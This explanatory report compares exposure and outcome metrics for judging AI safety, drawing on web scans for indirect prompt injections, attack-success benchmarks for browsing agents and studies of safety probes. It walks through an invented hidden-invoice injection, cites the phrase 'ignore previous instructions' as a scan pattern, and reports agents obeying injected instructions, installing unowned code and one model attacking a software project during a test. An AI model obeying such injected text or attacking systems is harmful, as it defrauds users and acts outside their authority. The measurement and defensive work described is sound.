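# Exposure-based and outcome-based metrics for judging whether an AI system is safe

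## What each kind of metric counts

A safety metric for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a number that developers, testers or regulators use to judge how much harm the system does or could do. Most safety metrics are one of two kinds. An *exposure metric* is a count or rate of the harmful inputs that reach an AI model, whatever the model then does. An *outcome metric* is a count or rate of harmful results. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which responds to text with text. Harmful inputs include a user's request for help with a crime, an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page, and poisoned examples in the data from which a model learns.

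Some outcome metrics, called *behaviour metrics*, count a model's harmful answers and actions. Others, called *harm metrics*, count damage in the world, such as injuries or lost money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar distinction in its guide to AI safety evaluations, between tests of a model's outputs and tests of the model's effect on users and connected systems. However, CSET's second category includes uplift studies, which compare how well people complete a task with and without the model and involve no actual harm. CSET acknowledges that many safety metrics are proxies, since evaluators will not carry out a biological attack to test whether a chatbot would help.

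### From attempt to harm

Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant that reads their email and can pay their bills. A fraudster emails one of them an invoice that looks like it came from a familiar supplier. The invoice also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to pay €4,000 into a new account. Fraudsters send 1,000 emails like this over a year.

The emails first go to an *input filter*, a classifier that blocks inputs it classes as harmful before they reach the model. The filter stops 900 and misses 100. An exposure metric counts those 100, and the share that got through, 10%, is the *reach rate*. The 1,000 emails sent are only attempts. Researchers who search the web for hidden instructions, as in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), are also counting attempts, because a page containing them can't affect a model that never opens it. The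 company could lower its reach rate with a stricter filter, but *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an overly aggressive filter also blocks harmless inputs. In this example, a genuine invoice would go unpaid, and counts of harmful inputs or harmful payments would not include it.

The white text is a *prompt injection*, which is text placed in a web page, email or file to make an AI system follow someone else's instructions. Security researchers call this form indirect, as opposed to direct injection, in which the attacker types the instruction into the system's own prompt. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and the email's text in the same input and, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains, cannot reliably tell which has authority. When the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools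 such as a payment service, an injected instruction can change which tool the model picks and which values it enters, in this case an account number.

The model obeys the hidden text in five of the 100 emails that reach it. Its *susceptibility*, the probability that it behaves harmfully given that a harmful input has reached it, is therefore about 5%. A *robust model* has low susceptibility to a stated class of inputs, and a *fragile model* has high susceptibility. The class matters because a model that ignores hidden text in invoices may still obey a forged message from the user's employer. With the other 95 emails, the model either pays the real bill and ignores the hidden text or declines to act. Declining to do what an input asks is a *refusal*, and developers train models to refuse requests that break their rules.

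A behaviour metric would count the five payment orders, which are not yet losses. The bank holds two of the payments because the account is new, sends the other three, and later recovers one of those. Two customers lose €4,000 each, so a harm metric would record two victims, or €8,000.

Testers usually write attacks themselves rather than wait for real fraudsters. They run the attacks against the system and report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack trials in which the attacker's stated goal is met, under a stated definition of success. The rate depends on that definition. When testers send their emails straight to the model, the invented system's rate is 5% if success means that the assistant orders the payment, and 3% if it means that the money leaves the bank. With the input filter switched on and all 1,000 emails in the denominator, the same two definitions give 0.5% and 0.3%.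 Without the definition, a reader cannot tell whether any of these figures describes the model, the filter, the bank or all of them together.

Real systems have more layers than this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers combining safety-trained models with input filters, output filters (which inspect the model's output before it leaves the system) and other monitors. It also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate. An output filter adds another point where counts can differ, because a model may write a harmful answer that no user sees.

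### The choice of denominator

The five fraudulent payment orders look very different depending on what one divides them by.

| Denominator | Size in the invented case | The five orders, expressed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1,000 fraudulent emails sent | 0.5% |
| Harmful input that reached the model | 100 emails | 5% |
| Query | 20 million emails of all kinds that the assistant read | 1 in 4 million |
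| User | 10,000 customers | 1 in 2,000 |
| Year | 1 | 5 |

All of these figures are correct, but they suit different people. An engineer who wants to improve the model needs the 5%, because it doesn't depend on how good the filter is or how many fraudsters there are. Someone deciding whether to sign up would rather know the figure per user, and a company advertising the system would choose one in 4 million.

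Some of the rates also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If fraudsters send another 1,000 clumsy emails and the filter catches them all, the rate per attempt halves to 0.25%, even though the assistant orders as many fraudulent payments as before. If customers subscribe to more newsletters and the assistant reads twice as much mail, the rate per query also halves.

The choice of metric matters more when attacks can be retried. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because researchers usually report the share of attack *goals* they met, possibly after many tries at each. If one try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Over 392 tries, a number Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published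 experiment, a 1% chance per try becomes about 98%. A tester could therefore honestly describe the same model as failing 1% of the time or 98% of the time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) takes the attacker's view, in which one success is enough and the useful quantity is the number of tries needed to get it, roughly 1/*p*.

Published figures on ChatGPT show the effect without any attacker. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs. The share of messages is a third of the share of users even though it also counts implicit signs, presumably because even people in crisis write mostly about other things. At about 850 million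 weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size in December 2025, 0.15% is about 1.3 million people a week.

People in distress are not attackers, but a wrong answer to their messages can do harm, so a count of those messages is an exposure metric. It doesn't measure how well the model answers. OpenAI tested that separately on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated version of its GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version, which cut the failure rate by more than half, from 23% to 9%. There is no obvious reason the update would change how many people in despair write to ChatGPT.

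### Two meanings of "exposure"

The word "exposure" is ambiguous. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect injected instructions from a model's internal activity, uses it for harmful input reaching the model, which is also its meaning in "exposure metric". Researchers who track AI accidents often use it for how much people use a system, counted in conversations, users or miles. *Usage volume* is a clearer name for this. In the email case, the exposure count is 100 and the usage volume is 20 million emails.

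Raw counts of accidents mean little without usage volume. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a rising number of reported incidents mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often that use goes wrong. They propose a method from epidemiology, which estimates harm separately from "exposure" ("the opportunity for harm to occur") and then compares the trends.

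Their worked example covers conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to about a third, but the number grew by a factor of 1.7, so whether the situation improved depends on whether bad responses are measured per conversation or in total.

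This example mixes both meanings of exposure, risky inputs and usage volume. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations about suicide by applying OpenAI's fixed 0.15% to a growing number of users, so the threefold rise reflects only growth in usage. Their measure of harm is a behaviour metric in this report's terms, because it counts answers rather than injuries. The estimated levels are also probably much too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The direction of the trend is more credible than the totals in the millions.

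### Older relatives in epidemiology and content moderation

Epidemiologists have long counted exposure and disease separately. Exposure is contact with a suspected cause, such as tobacco smoke or an infectious patient, and disease is the outcome. They record both because many exposed people stay well. Whether an exposed person falls ill depends partly on susceptibility, which a vaccine lowers without reducing contact with infected people. The analogy with AI is weaker when someone intends the harm. An epidemiologist can at least try to trace a patient's contacts, but Mengesha and colleagues found that their method could not classify trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

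Social media companies faced the same problem before chatbots were common. In 2018 Facebook began publishing *prevalence*, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. Staff sample views and label what people saw, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. Facebook (2019) compared the method to measuring the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air.

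Facebook wanted to know the total impact of bad content, but the prevalence figure it published covered only views. In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, Schultz (2018), then the company's head of analytics, defined total impact as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. He wrote that views are relatively easy to count, but he had no number for the impact of each view, and he conceded that Facebook could not put a view of terrorist propaganda and a view of child abuse on one numerical scale. The company ranked types of content by severity instead.

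Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2025 to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to events in the world. Over the same period, nudity and sexual activity fell from about 0.10% to 0.07%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The metric alone does not show whether a change came from the supply of bad content or from the filter.

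Even at a prevalence of 0.20%, a person who scrolls past 500 posts will see one violating post on average. Counts per person tend to look worse than counts per view. In an internal survey by Instagram (2024), which Meta also owns, 51.6% of respondents reported at least one bad experience on the app in the previous seven days. (The company ran the survey in 2021, and it became public as a court exhibit.) The comparison with prevalence is loose, because the 22 experiences in the survey included app crashes and seeing too many advertisements as well as bullying and unwanted sexual advances. But each person answered questions about only five of the 22, so the share who had any of them must have been at least as high.

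Prevalence does not count harm from posts that break no rules, such as the sleep a teenager may lose by staying up to read them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

In one respect, the platforms had an easier problem. When a violating post gets past Facebook's filters, a person sees it, whereas a harmful input that gets past an AI company's filters reaches a model, which may not act on it. An exposure count for a model is therefore a step further from human harm than a count of views, and how much further depends on the model. The email assistant described above let 100 fraudulent invoices through its filter in a year and acted on five. A rival might let only 10 through but act on eight. Its maker could truthfully report a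 tenth of the exposure, even though its customers would face more fraudulent payments.

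## Counting the harmful inputs that reach a model

In the invented email case, the company knows that 100 fraudulent invoices got past its filter. A real company would not know this, because its filter log lists the inputs that the filter blocked, and the harmful inputs that reached the model are the ones that the filter failed to recognise. An exposure count therefore has to be an estimate.

A company can start from the log and estimate how many harmful inputs the filter missed. It runs the filter on a labelled set, which contains inputs that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. If the filter misses 10% of the harmful inputs in the set and the log has 900 correct blocks, the company can estimate that about 100 more harmful inputs got through. The company can also run a classifier over its traffic without blocking anything and count what it flags. Researchers outside the company,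 who have neither the log nor the traffic, can scan the sources that a model reads, such as web pages, and count the harmful material there. All of these methods rely on a detector, and most problems with exposure counts come from the detector's mistakes.

### Scanning the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The pages came from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, and made up about half of its October 2025 edition.

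The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, some individually and others in groups with the same wording and position, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. About one page in 124,000 contained a confirmed injection.

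How many injections reach a model depends on what people use it for, because agents do not pick pages at random. An agent that reads a million pages will therefore not necessarily encounter eight injections. Injections are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites would probably encounter fewer. One that compares prices or looks for jobs might encounter more, since shopping sites and job listings had higher rates even near the top of the popularity ranking.

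The size of the problem also depends on whether one counts pages or hosts. A site owner can put the same instruction on every page, and one instruction in the data, which asks for a story on some topic, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, which catalogue machines connected to the internet, and found another 3,312 injections. These raised the number of injections by 27% but the number of hosts sevenfold, from 285 to 2,042.

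All of these figures are lower bounds, and nobody knows how many injections they miss. A search for known phrases misses injections in other languages and in disguised or unusual wording. The team searched only text, so it also missed instructions inside images, which matter for agents that work from screenshots. Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login, including much of social media. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, in which case the archive holds a clean copy of the page.

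The team also tested whether models would follow the injections. They picked 100 distinct injections at random, gave 13 models the pages containing them, and asked for a summary. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the page's code), the server's raw response, and a snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it. The researchers checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

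| Type of model | Trials | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 195 (16.2%) | 57 (4.8%) |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 284 (14.2%) | 414 (20.7%) |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 144 (12.0%) | 166 (13.8%) |
| Closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 31 (3.9%) | 201 (25.1%) |

Anyone can download the open models, while companies such as OpenAI keep the closed ones on their own servers. The small models were clearly the most vulnerable. The differences among the other groups are less certain, because five successes in 800 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.5%. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

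The low injection success rates on HTML pages and raw responses are partly due to models crashing. Both formats are long, and models failed on 20.3% of HTML pages and 25.8% of raw responses, compared with 0.7% of plain-text pages. A model that crashes does not follow an injection, but that does not make it robust. These failures explain only part of the difference, since counting only completed trials raises the success rate on raw responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%, still far below the 3.9% on plain text. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey injections. The researchers suggest that plain text is riskier because it loses the signs that someone hid the instruction, such as a tag that makes it invisible.

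These trials measure susceptibility to injections in one simple task. An agent with access to email or money might be more or less susceptible, and an injection that causes a payment does much more damage than one that spoils a summary.

### Newer counts

Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl. It looked for suspicious phrases, used its language model, Gemini, to judge whether each one belonged on the page, and had people review the results. In April 2026 it reported that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections it found were crude, and few used the more advanced attacks that security researchers had already published.

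Google gave the percentage without the counts, so the 32% rise could be 25 more injections or 2,500 more. Common Crawl's editions also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and a larger edition would contain more injections even if the web had not changed. Google did not say whether it adjusted for this. The rise is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the size of the threat.

A more recent scan covers only HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined 217 million responses from the September 2026 edition of Common Crawl. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents. The scan found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites, but nearly all of these headers just pointed to another file. Only 30 sites sent injections, and 22 of those were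 pranks. A week later, the company reported that two of 113,457 sites had an injection in their llms.txt file, where site owners leave information for language models.

Andrews found 30 sites, and Khodayari's team found 5,408 header injections on Common Crawl a year earlier, but the difference doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. Andrews counted sites in a tenth of one edition, while the earlier team counted injections in half of another. The earlier team also accepted every match in a header as genuine, on the grounds that such phrases have no ordinary use there. There is not yet a series of counts, made the same way over several years, that would show a trend.

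Security companies have found individual injections that would do real damage. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. In July, Mascellino's (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that Zscaler had found sites that try to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. These discoveries show that some attackers are after money, but not how many.

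### When most alarms are false

Khodayari's team could check its matches by hand because there were fewer than 28,000 of them, many nearly identical. A popular chatbot receives far too many messages for that, so the company running it has to rely on a classifier. If harmful messages are rare, even a good classifier's count can be ten times too high.

Suppose a million prompts arrive and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. The classifier has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of harmful prompts, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning it passes 99% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That makes 10,890 flags, about eleven times the number of harmful prompts, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

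Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen people for a rare disease. They correct for it with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If *h* is the true share of harmful prompts, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then the share that the classifier flags is

*f* = *h* × *Se* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *Sp*)

and solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

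In the example, *f* is 0.01089, so *h* is 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate.

The formula is reliable only if the specificity is known very precisely. If the specificity on real traffic is 99.1% but the company believes it is 99%, the classifier flags 9,891 prompts and the formula gives an estimate of minus 122 harmful prompts. Testing the classifier on 10,000 harmless prompts would not measure the specificity precisely enough, because sampling error would still leave a margin of about ±2,200 on an estimate of 1,000 harmful prompts.

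Having people read a random sample of the flagged prompts is cheaper. If they read 1,000 and find that 83 are truly harmful, the company can estimate that about 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct. Dividing 900 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 1,000 harmful prompts, with a margin of about ±200. The web researchers in effect took the first step when they threw out their false matches, but they could not correct for the matches they missed because they did not know their sensitivity.

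Sensitivity is harder to measure, because reading the flagged prompts doesn't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. A labelled set gives an estimate, but the people who wrote its examples may not have anticipated everything real users try. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts in the labelled set but only 45% in real traffic. If it correctly flags 900 prompts, the traffic contained 2,000 harmful prompts, but the labelled set's rate would imply 1,000, and the log of flagged prompts would be the same in both cases.

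False alarms can also hide a trend. If the number of harmful prompts doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the classifier would flag 11,780 prompts instead of 10,890, a rise of only 8%.

Even after correction, the number of flags can differ from the number of harmful prompts that reach the model, depending on whether the classifier blocks what it flags. If it only monitors traffic, all 1,000 harmful prompts reach the model. If it filters inputs, 100 reach the model, and none of those is in the log.

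### Harmful requests and harmful replies

A detector that recognised every harmful request would solve these counting problems, but it might not predict what the model does next. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at Fujitsu, measured how much these two tasks differ.

One study examined *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. In one example, a user asks Meta's Llama 3.1 for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refuses. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gives this one a score of 0.998 out of 1, while a probe trained to predict unsafe replies gives it 0.069. Both scores are correct, because the request is harmful and the reply is safe. An exposure metric would therefore count this request, but a behaviour metric would not.

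To compare the tasks, Li and colleagues used a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a harmful request, than to a randomly chosen negative one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. (AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful requests are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.)

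Li and colleagues gave the same 1,000 requests to four models and compared probes with *judges*, separate language models that rate a text's safety. The probes averaged 0.98 at recognising harmful requests, and a pool of three judges averaged 0.90. The probes averaged 0.83 at telling which replies were unsafe, and the judges averaged 0.84. Compared with the single best judge for each task, the probes scored 0.018 higher on requests and 0.010 lower on replies. Li and colleagues call these last two gaps exploratory because they picked the best judge and the best probe after seeing the results.

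The results also depended a good deal on what the probes were compared with. When the baseline was a list of 16 typical refusal phrases instead of a judge, the probes appeared to outperform it by about 0.4. A developer who published only that comparison could make a probe look far better at safety monitoring than it is.

A model's internal activity can still hold information about its behaviour. In a follow-up study, Li and colleagues trained a new reader directly on whether replies were safe. It uses the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For Llama it reached an AUROC of 0.983, and 0.973 on harmful requests alone, where recognising a harmful topic does not help.

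| Model | Probe: is the request harmful? | Probe: is the reply unsafe? | New reader: will the reply be unsafe? | New reader, harmful requests only | Unsafe replies to 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 174 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 52 |

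The probes and the new reader are not directly comparable, because the follow-up used new replies in a different chat format. It also fixed a flaw in the original test, in which numbers in the prompts happened to correlate with the answers. Still, the Gemma row shows that a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and be mediocre at separating unsafe from safe replies, so a tool meant to predict how a model behaves should be trained on examples of its behaviour.

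The last column is more important for exposure metrics. Half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, so an exposure count would be 500 for every model, yet Mistral gave about four times as many unsafe replies as Qwen3. The exact numbers should be read with some caution because other language models, rather than people, judged which replies were unsafe, and all four models tested are small.

### What exposure counts miss

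Detectors tend to do worse on material unlike their training data. When Li and colleagues tried request detectors on 800 prompts from another collection, the AUROC was about 0.88, whereas the original probes had averaged 0.98 on familiar material. On requests that mixed English with another language, the original probes scored close to chance against a safety model's labels, and retraining them in ten languages barely helped. Such errors affect counts as well as filters. A company whose detector handles mixed-language requests badly could report low exposure among the users who write them because it missed their harmful requests.

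Even a perfect reader of text would struggle with inputs whose harm depends on intent. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose. On the web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* sorted its combined total of 15,387 injections by purpose, with some injections in more than one group:

- 8,469 try to make the AI produce garbage, such as random numbers.
- 4,093 try to protect personal data or copyrighted work.
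- 3,096 try to identify bots, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word.
- 1,521 promote a product, a person or a source.
- 157 contain commands, some of which would delete files or databases.
- 13 try to steal information.

People may disagree about whether a request not to reuse someone's biography is a "harmful input". A company whose crawler ignores the request may see it as an attack on its system, while the person in the biography may see it as a polite notice. Google found sites with instructions for AI summaries to include useful context for readers. It classed these instructions as benign but noted that the same technique could add misinformation. Counts of 15,387 and 13 harmful inputs would both be misleading.

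The harm also depends on what the agent can do. Forcepoint's researchers note that an injection poses little risk to an AI that can only summarise pages and a serious one to an AI that can send emails or make payments. The user's instructions also matter, even when the injection and the exposure count stay the same. Andrews placed test instructions in headers and found that three Claude models did not act on them by default, but obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions.

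Some harm occurs without a harmful input. In August 2026, Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) relayed a report that documentation on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many AI agents then installed automatically. A search for "ignore previous instructions" would not flag an installation guide. A model can also misbehave during a legitimate task, as one did in July 2026 when it attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Exposure metrics do not capture this kind of failure, even with a better detector.

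### What exposure counts do well

An exposure count can rise before anyone gets hurt. Forcepoint found one injection spread across many sites that looked like a trial run, possibly to learn which AI systems were vulnerable before a more serious attack. A harm metric would show nothing at that stage. Researchers can also use web archives to study past exposure. Khodayari's team retrieved old copies of the affected pages it had found, and about two thirds of those archived a year earlier already contained an injection. The figure leaves out injections that site owners had since removed, so it can't show whether the total grew, but it does show that many injections stay in place for a long time.

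Exposure measurements are also quick, since they need no reply from the model. Li and colleagues found that processing a prompt took about 1.2% of the time needed to write a reply and have a judge rate it. In a separate simulation, a probe screened all the requests and sent only the most doubtful 35% to the judges, which preserved 99% of the judges' AUROC. They did not measure how many unsafe replies this setup would miss, which a company would want to know before relying on it.

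Counting harmful inputs also yields more data than counting successful attacks. The web study confirmed 12,075 injections, enough to break down by purpose, location and wording, but the 81 successes across all 5,200 trials are barely enough to compare four types of model. The larger count overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the injections came from only 285 hosts and many are copies of one another. One site owner could remove hundreds of them by deleting a line from a page template.

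But the copying also helps defenders. Just 54 patterns of wording account for 95% of the injections in the combined data, so a filter that recognises those patterns would stop most of the known ones. Attackers can read the same research and change their wording, though, so the list will not stay useful for long. About 87% of the injections are invisible to human readers, so an agent could also treat hidden text as suspicious. Models obeyed more often when they received plain text, which gives developers a reason to keep some of a page's structure when they pass it to a model.

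Google keeps its defences up to date with a catalogue of attacks on Workspace, its suite of email and office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how staff reproduce each newly discovered attack and generate many variants of it. They use some of the variants to train detectors and hold back others for testing. For urgent threats, they can block a pattern by changing a setting, without waiting to retrain a model. To test a new defence, they run simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail with and without it, and compare how many succeed.

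## Counting harmful behaviour in tests

When Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail to test a defence, it counts the ones that succeed. Most tests of an agent's behaviour produce a similar count, but researchers define success differently. An agent might read a hidden instruction and ignore it, click on a link and then return to work, or carry out the attacker's whole plan. Changing the definition of success can reverse the ranking of two models.

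### How far an attack gets

If the fraudulent invoice from the email example also links to a page with further instructions, the attack can fail at several stages.

| What the assistant does | In the email example | Why the attack might get no further |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the harmful input | It opens the fraudster's email | It ignores the hidden text |
| Engages with it | It clicks on the link | It closes the page and returns to the user's task |
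| Starts to follow it | It begins to add a new payee | It gets lost or changes course |
| Calls the harmful tool | It sends a payment order | The account number has a typing error |
| Changes the environment | The bank's records show a pending payment | It notices and cancels the payment |
| Completes the attacker's goal | The fraudster has the money | |

The first row is exposure, and a test that doesn't measure it can credit an agent with resisting an attack it never saw. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injections that tamper with the user's own task, therefore labels injections the agent never read separately from those it read but did not act on. For one attack method in *Conartist* (2026), 401 attacks reached the agent and 298 of them did not lead to the malicious operation, so the agent's susceptibility to that method was about 26%.

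Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, measured engagement and completion separately. They gave agents based on eight models ordinary tasks on working imitations of nine websites, including Facebook, GitHub and Walmart. In most of their attacks, the attacker uses a button or link to lure the agent to another page, then uses text on that page to try to make it do something harmful, such as send a message or change an account setting. One program records whether the agent clicks, and another checks the website's records at the end to see whether the attacker's goal is in effect.

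Pop-ups drew a click in 52.4% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 17.1%. Banners that warn of some invented problem drew a click in 47.0% and succeeded in 17.8%. A tester who counts clicks would therefore call pop-ups the greater danger, while one who counts completed goals would see no real difference. The models also change places:

| Model | Clicked on the pop-up | Completed the attacker's goal |
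|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.1% | 37.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 45.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked more often than GLM-5V-Turbo, but GLM-5V-Turbo completed the attacker's goal almost three times as often. A click takes the agent to a page where the attacker can try again, so the click rate gives some warning of what a better attack might achieve. The completion rate is closer to the damage these attacks would do now. The gaps of a point or two at the bottom of the table mean little, since each model faced 900 attacks spread over five types.

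Whether a test counts a harmful goal as completed also depends on when testers check. Huang and colleagues count a goal only if it is still in effect when the agent stops, so an agent that makes a private profile public and then changes it back counts as having recovered. That seems right for a setting, but less so for a password that a stranger has already read, since the agent can't undo the disclosure.

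An attack can also fail at its own goal and still stop the agent from finishing the user's task. The agents completed 61.9% of users' tasks when nobody attacked them and 44.4% under attack. An attack success rate does not include this drop. Sometimes the attacker wants the user's task to fail. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injections, describes agents that treat a fake business rule as real and stop work. A careless tester might record this as a refusal and count it in the agent's favour.

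### When weakness looks like safety

The agents in Huang and colleagues' study failed almost four in ten harmless tasks when they were not under attack, so some of the attacks may have failed for the same reasons. About a third of the attackers' goals take at least ten actions, and an agent that clicks on a pop-up but never completes the goal may have recognised the trick or may just have failed to carry out the steps.

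This problem became prominent with WASP, a 2025 benchmark in which agents work on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) says that WASP combines 21 attacker goals with two harmless tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. WASP scores each attack separately on whether the injection diverts the agent from the user's task and whether the agent completes the attacker's goal.

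Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, ran WASP on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B without any added defence. Injections diverted the model in 20.2% of tests, but it completed the attacker's goal in only 2.4% (17 and 2 of 84 tests, judging by the percentages). The second figure alone could overstate the model's robustness, because lack of skill probably explains much of the low rate. The model also failed more than a third of WASP's harmless tasks, which take only a step or two, and many of the attackers' goals, such as creating an access token, take more.

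People who cite WASP do not always make clear which score they mean. To be cautious, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counts a diverted agent as a successful attack. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%". That range probably refers to diversions, but a reader could easily take it to mean completed attacks.

Later studies have tried to separate resistance from inability. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each attack with a similar harmless task. If an attack tries to make the agent download a malicious file, for example, the harmless task is to download a file from the same page. An agent that avoids the harmful action but can do the harmless one has resisted. If it can do neither, the test doesn't measure its security. The researchers compared six *harnesses*, the software that connects a model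 to a browser, each with seven models. The figures below, calculated from their published rates, cover the harness with the lowest attack success rate and the one best at completing tasks.

| Out of 100 attacks | Agent-E | Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out the harmful action | 12 | 36 |
| It avoids the harmful action but can do the harmless twin | 49 | 49 |
| It can do neither | 39 | 15 |

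A simple count would show that 88 of 100 attacks failed against Agent-E, but 39 of those could have failed because the agent was unable to carry them out. Both harnesses demonstrably resisted the same number of attacks.

Wu and colleagues exclude the last row, which gives attack success rates of 20% for Agent-E and 42% for Skyvern 2.0. This is fairer than the simple count, but it scores Agent-E on a smaller and probably easier set of tasks. If a more capable Agent-E obeyed all 39 attacks in the last row, its rate would be 51%, and the same assumption gives 51% for Skyvern 2.0. Wu and colleagues checked extreme assumptions of this kind and found that the choice of harness still had a statistically significant effect, but this does not settle which of these two agents is safer.

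AgentDojo, an older benchmark with simulated email, banking and travel services, has a simpler check. It also gives the agent the attacker's task directly, as though the user had asked for it (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). If the agent fails even then, its failure to complete the task under attack is not evidence that it resisted the attack. However, a model might refuse the direct request because it is harmful, and so look less able than it is.

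In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (October 2026), Seip, Markovinović and Hein adapted WASP to vary how much work the attacker's goal requires. They were concerned that an agent may appear to resist an injection only because obeying it takes too many steps. In their version, the agent can achieve some goals on its current page, others one page away, and others only after visiting several pages. They also added a goal that only requires following a link. If an agent ignores the easy injections as well as the hard ones, lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

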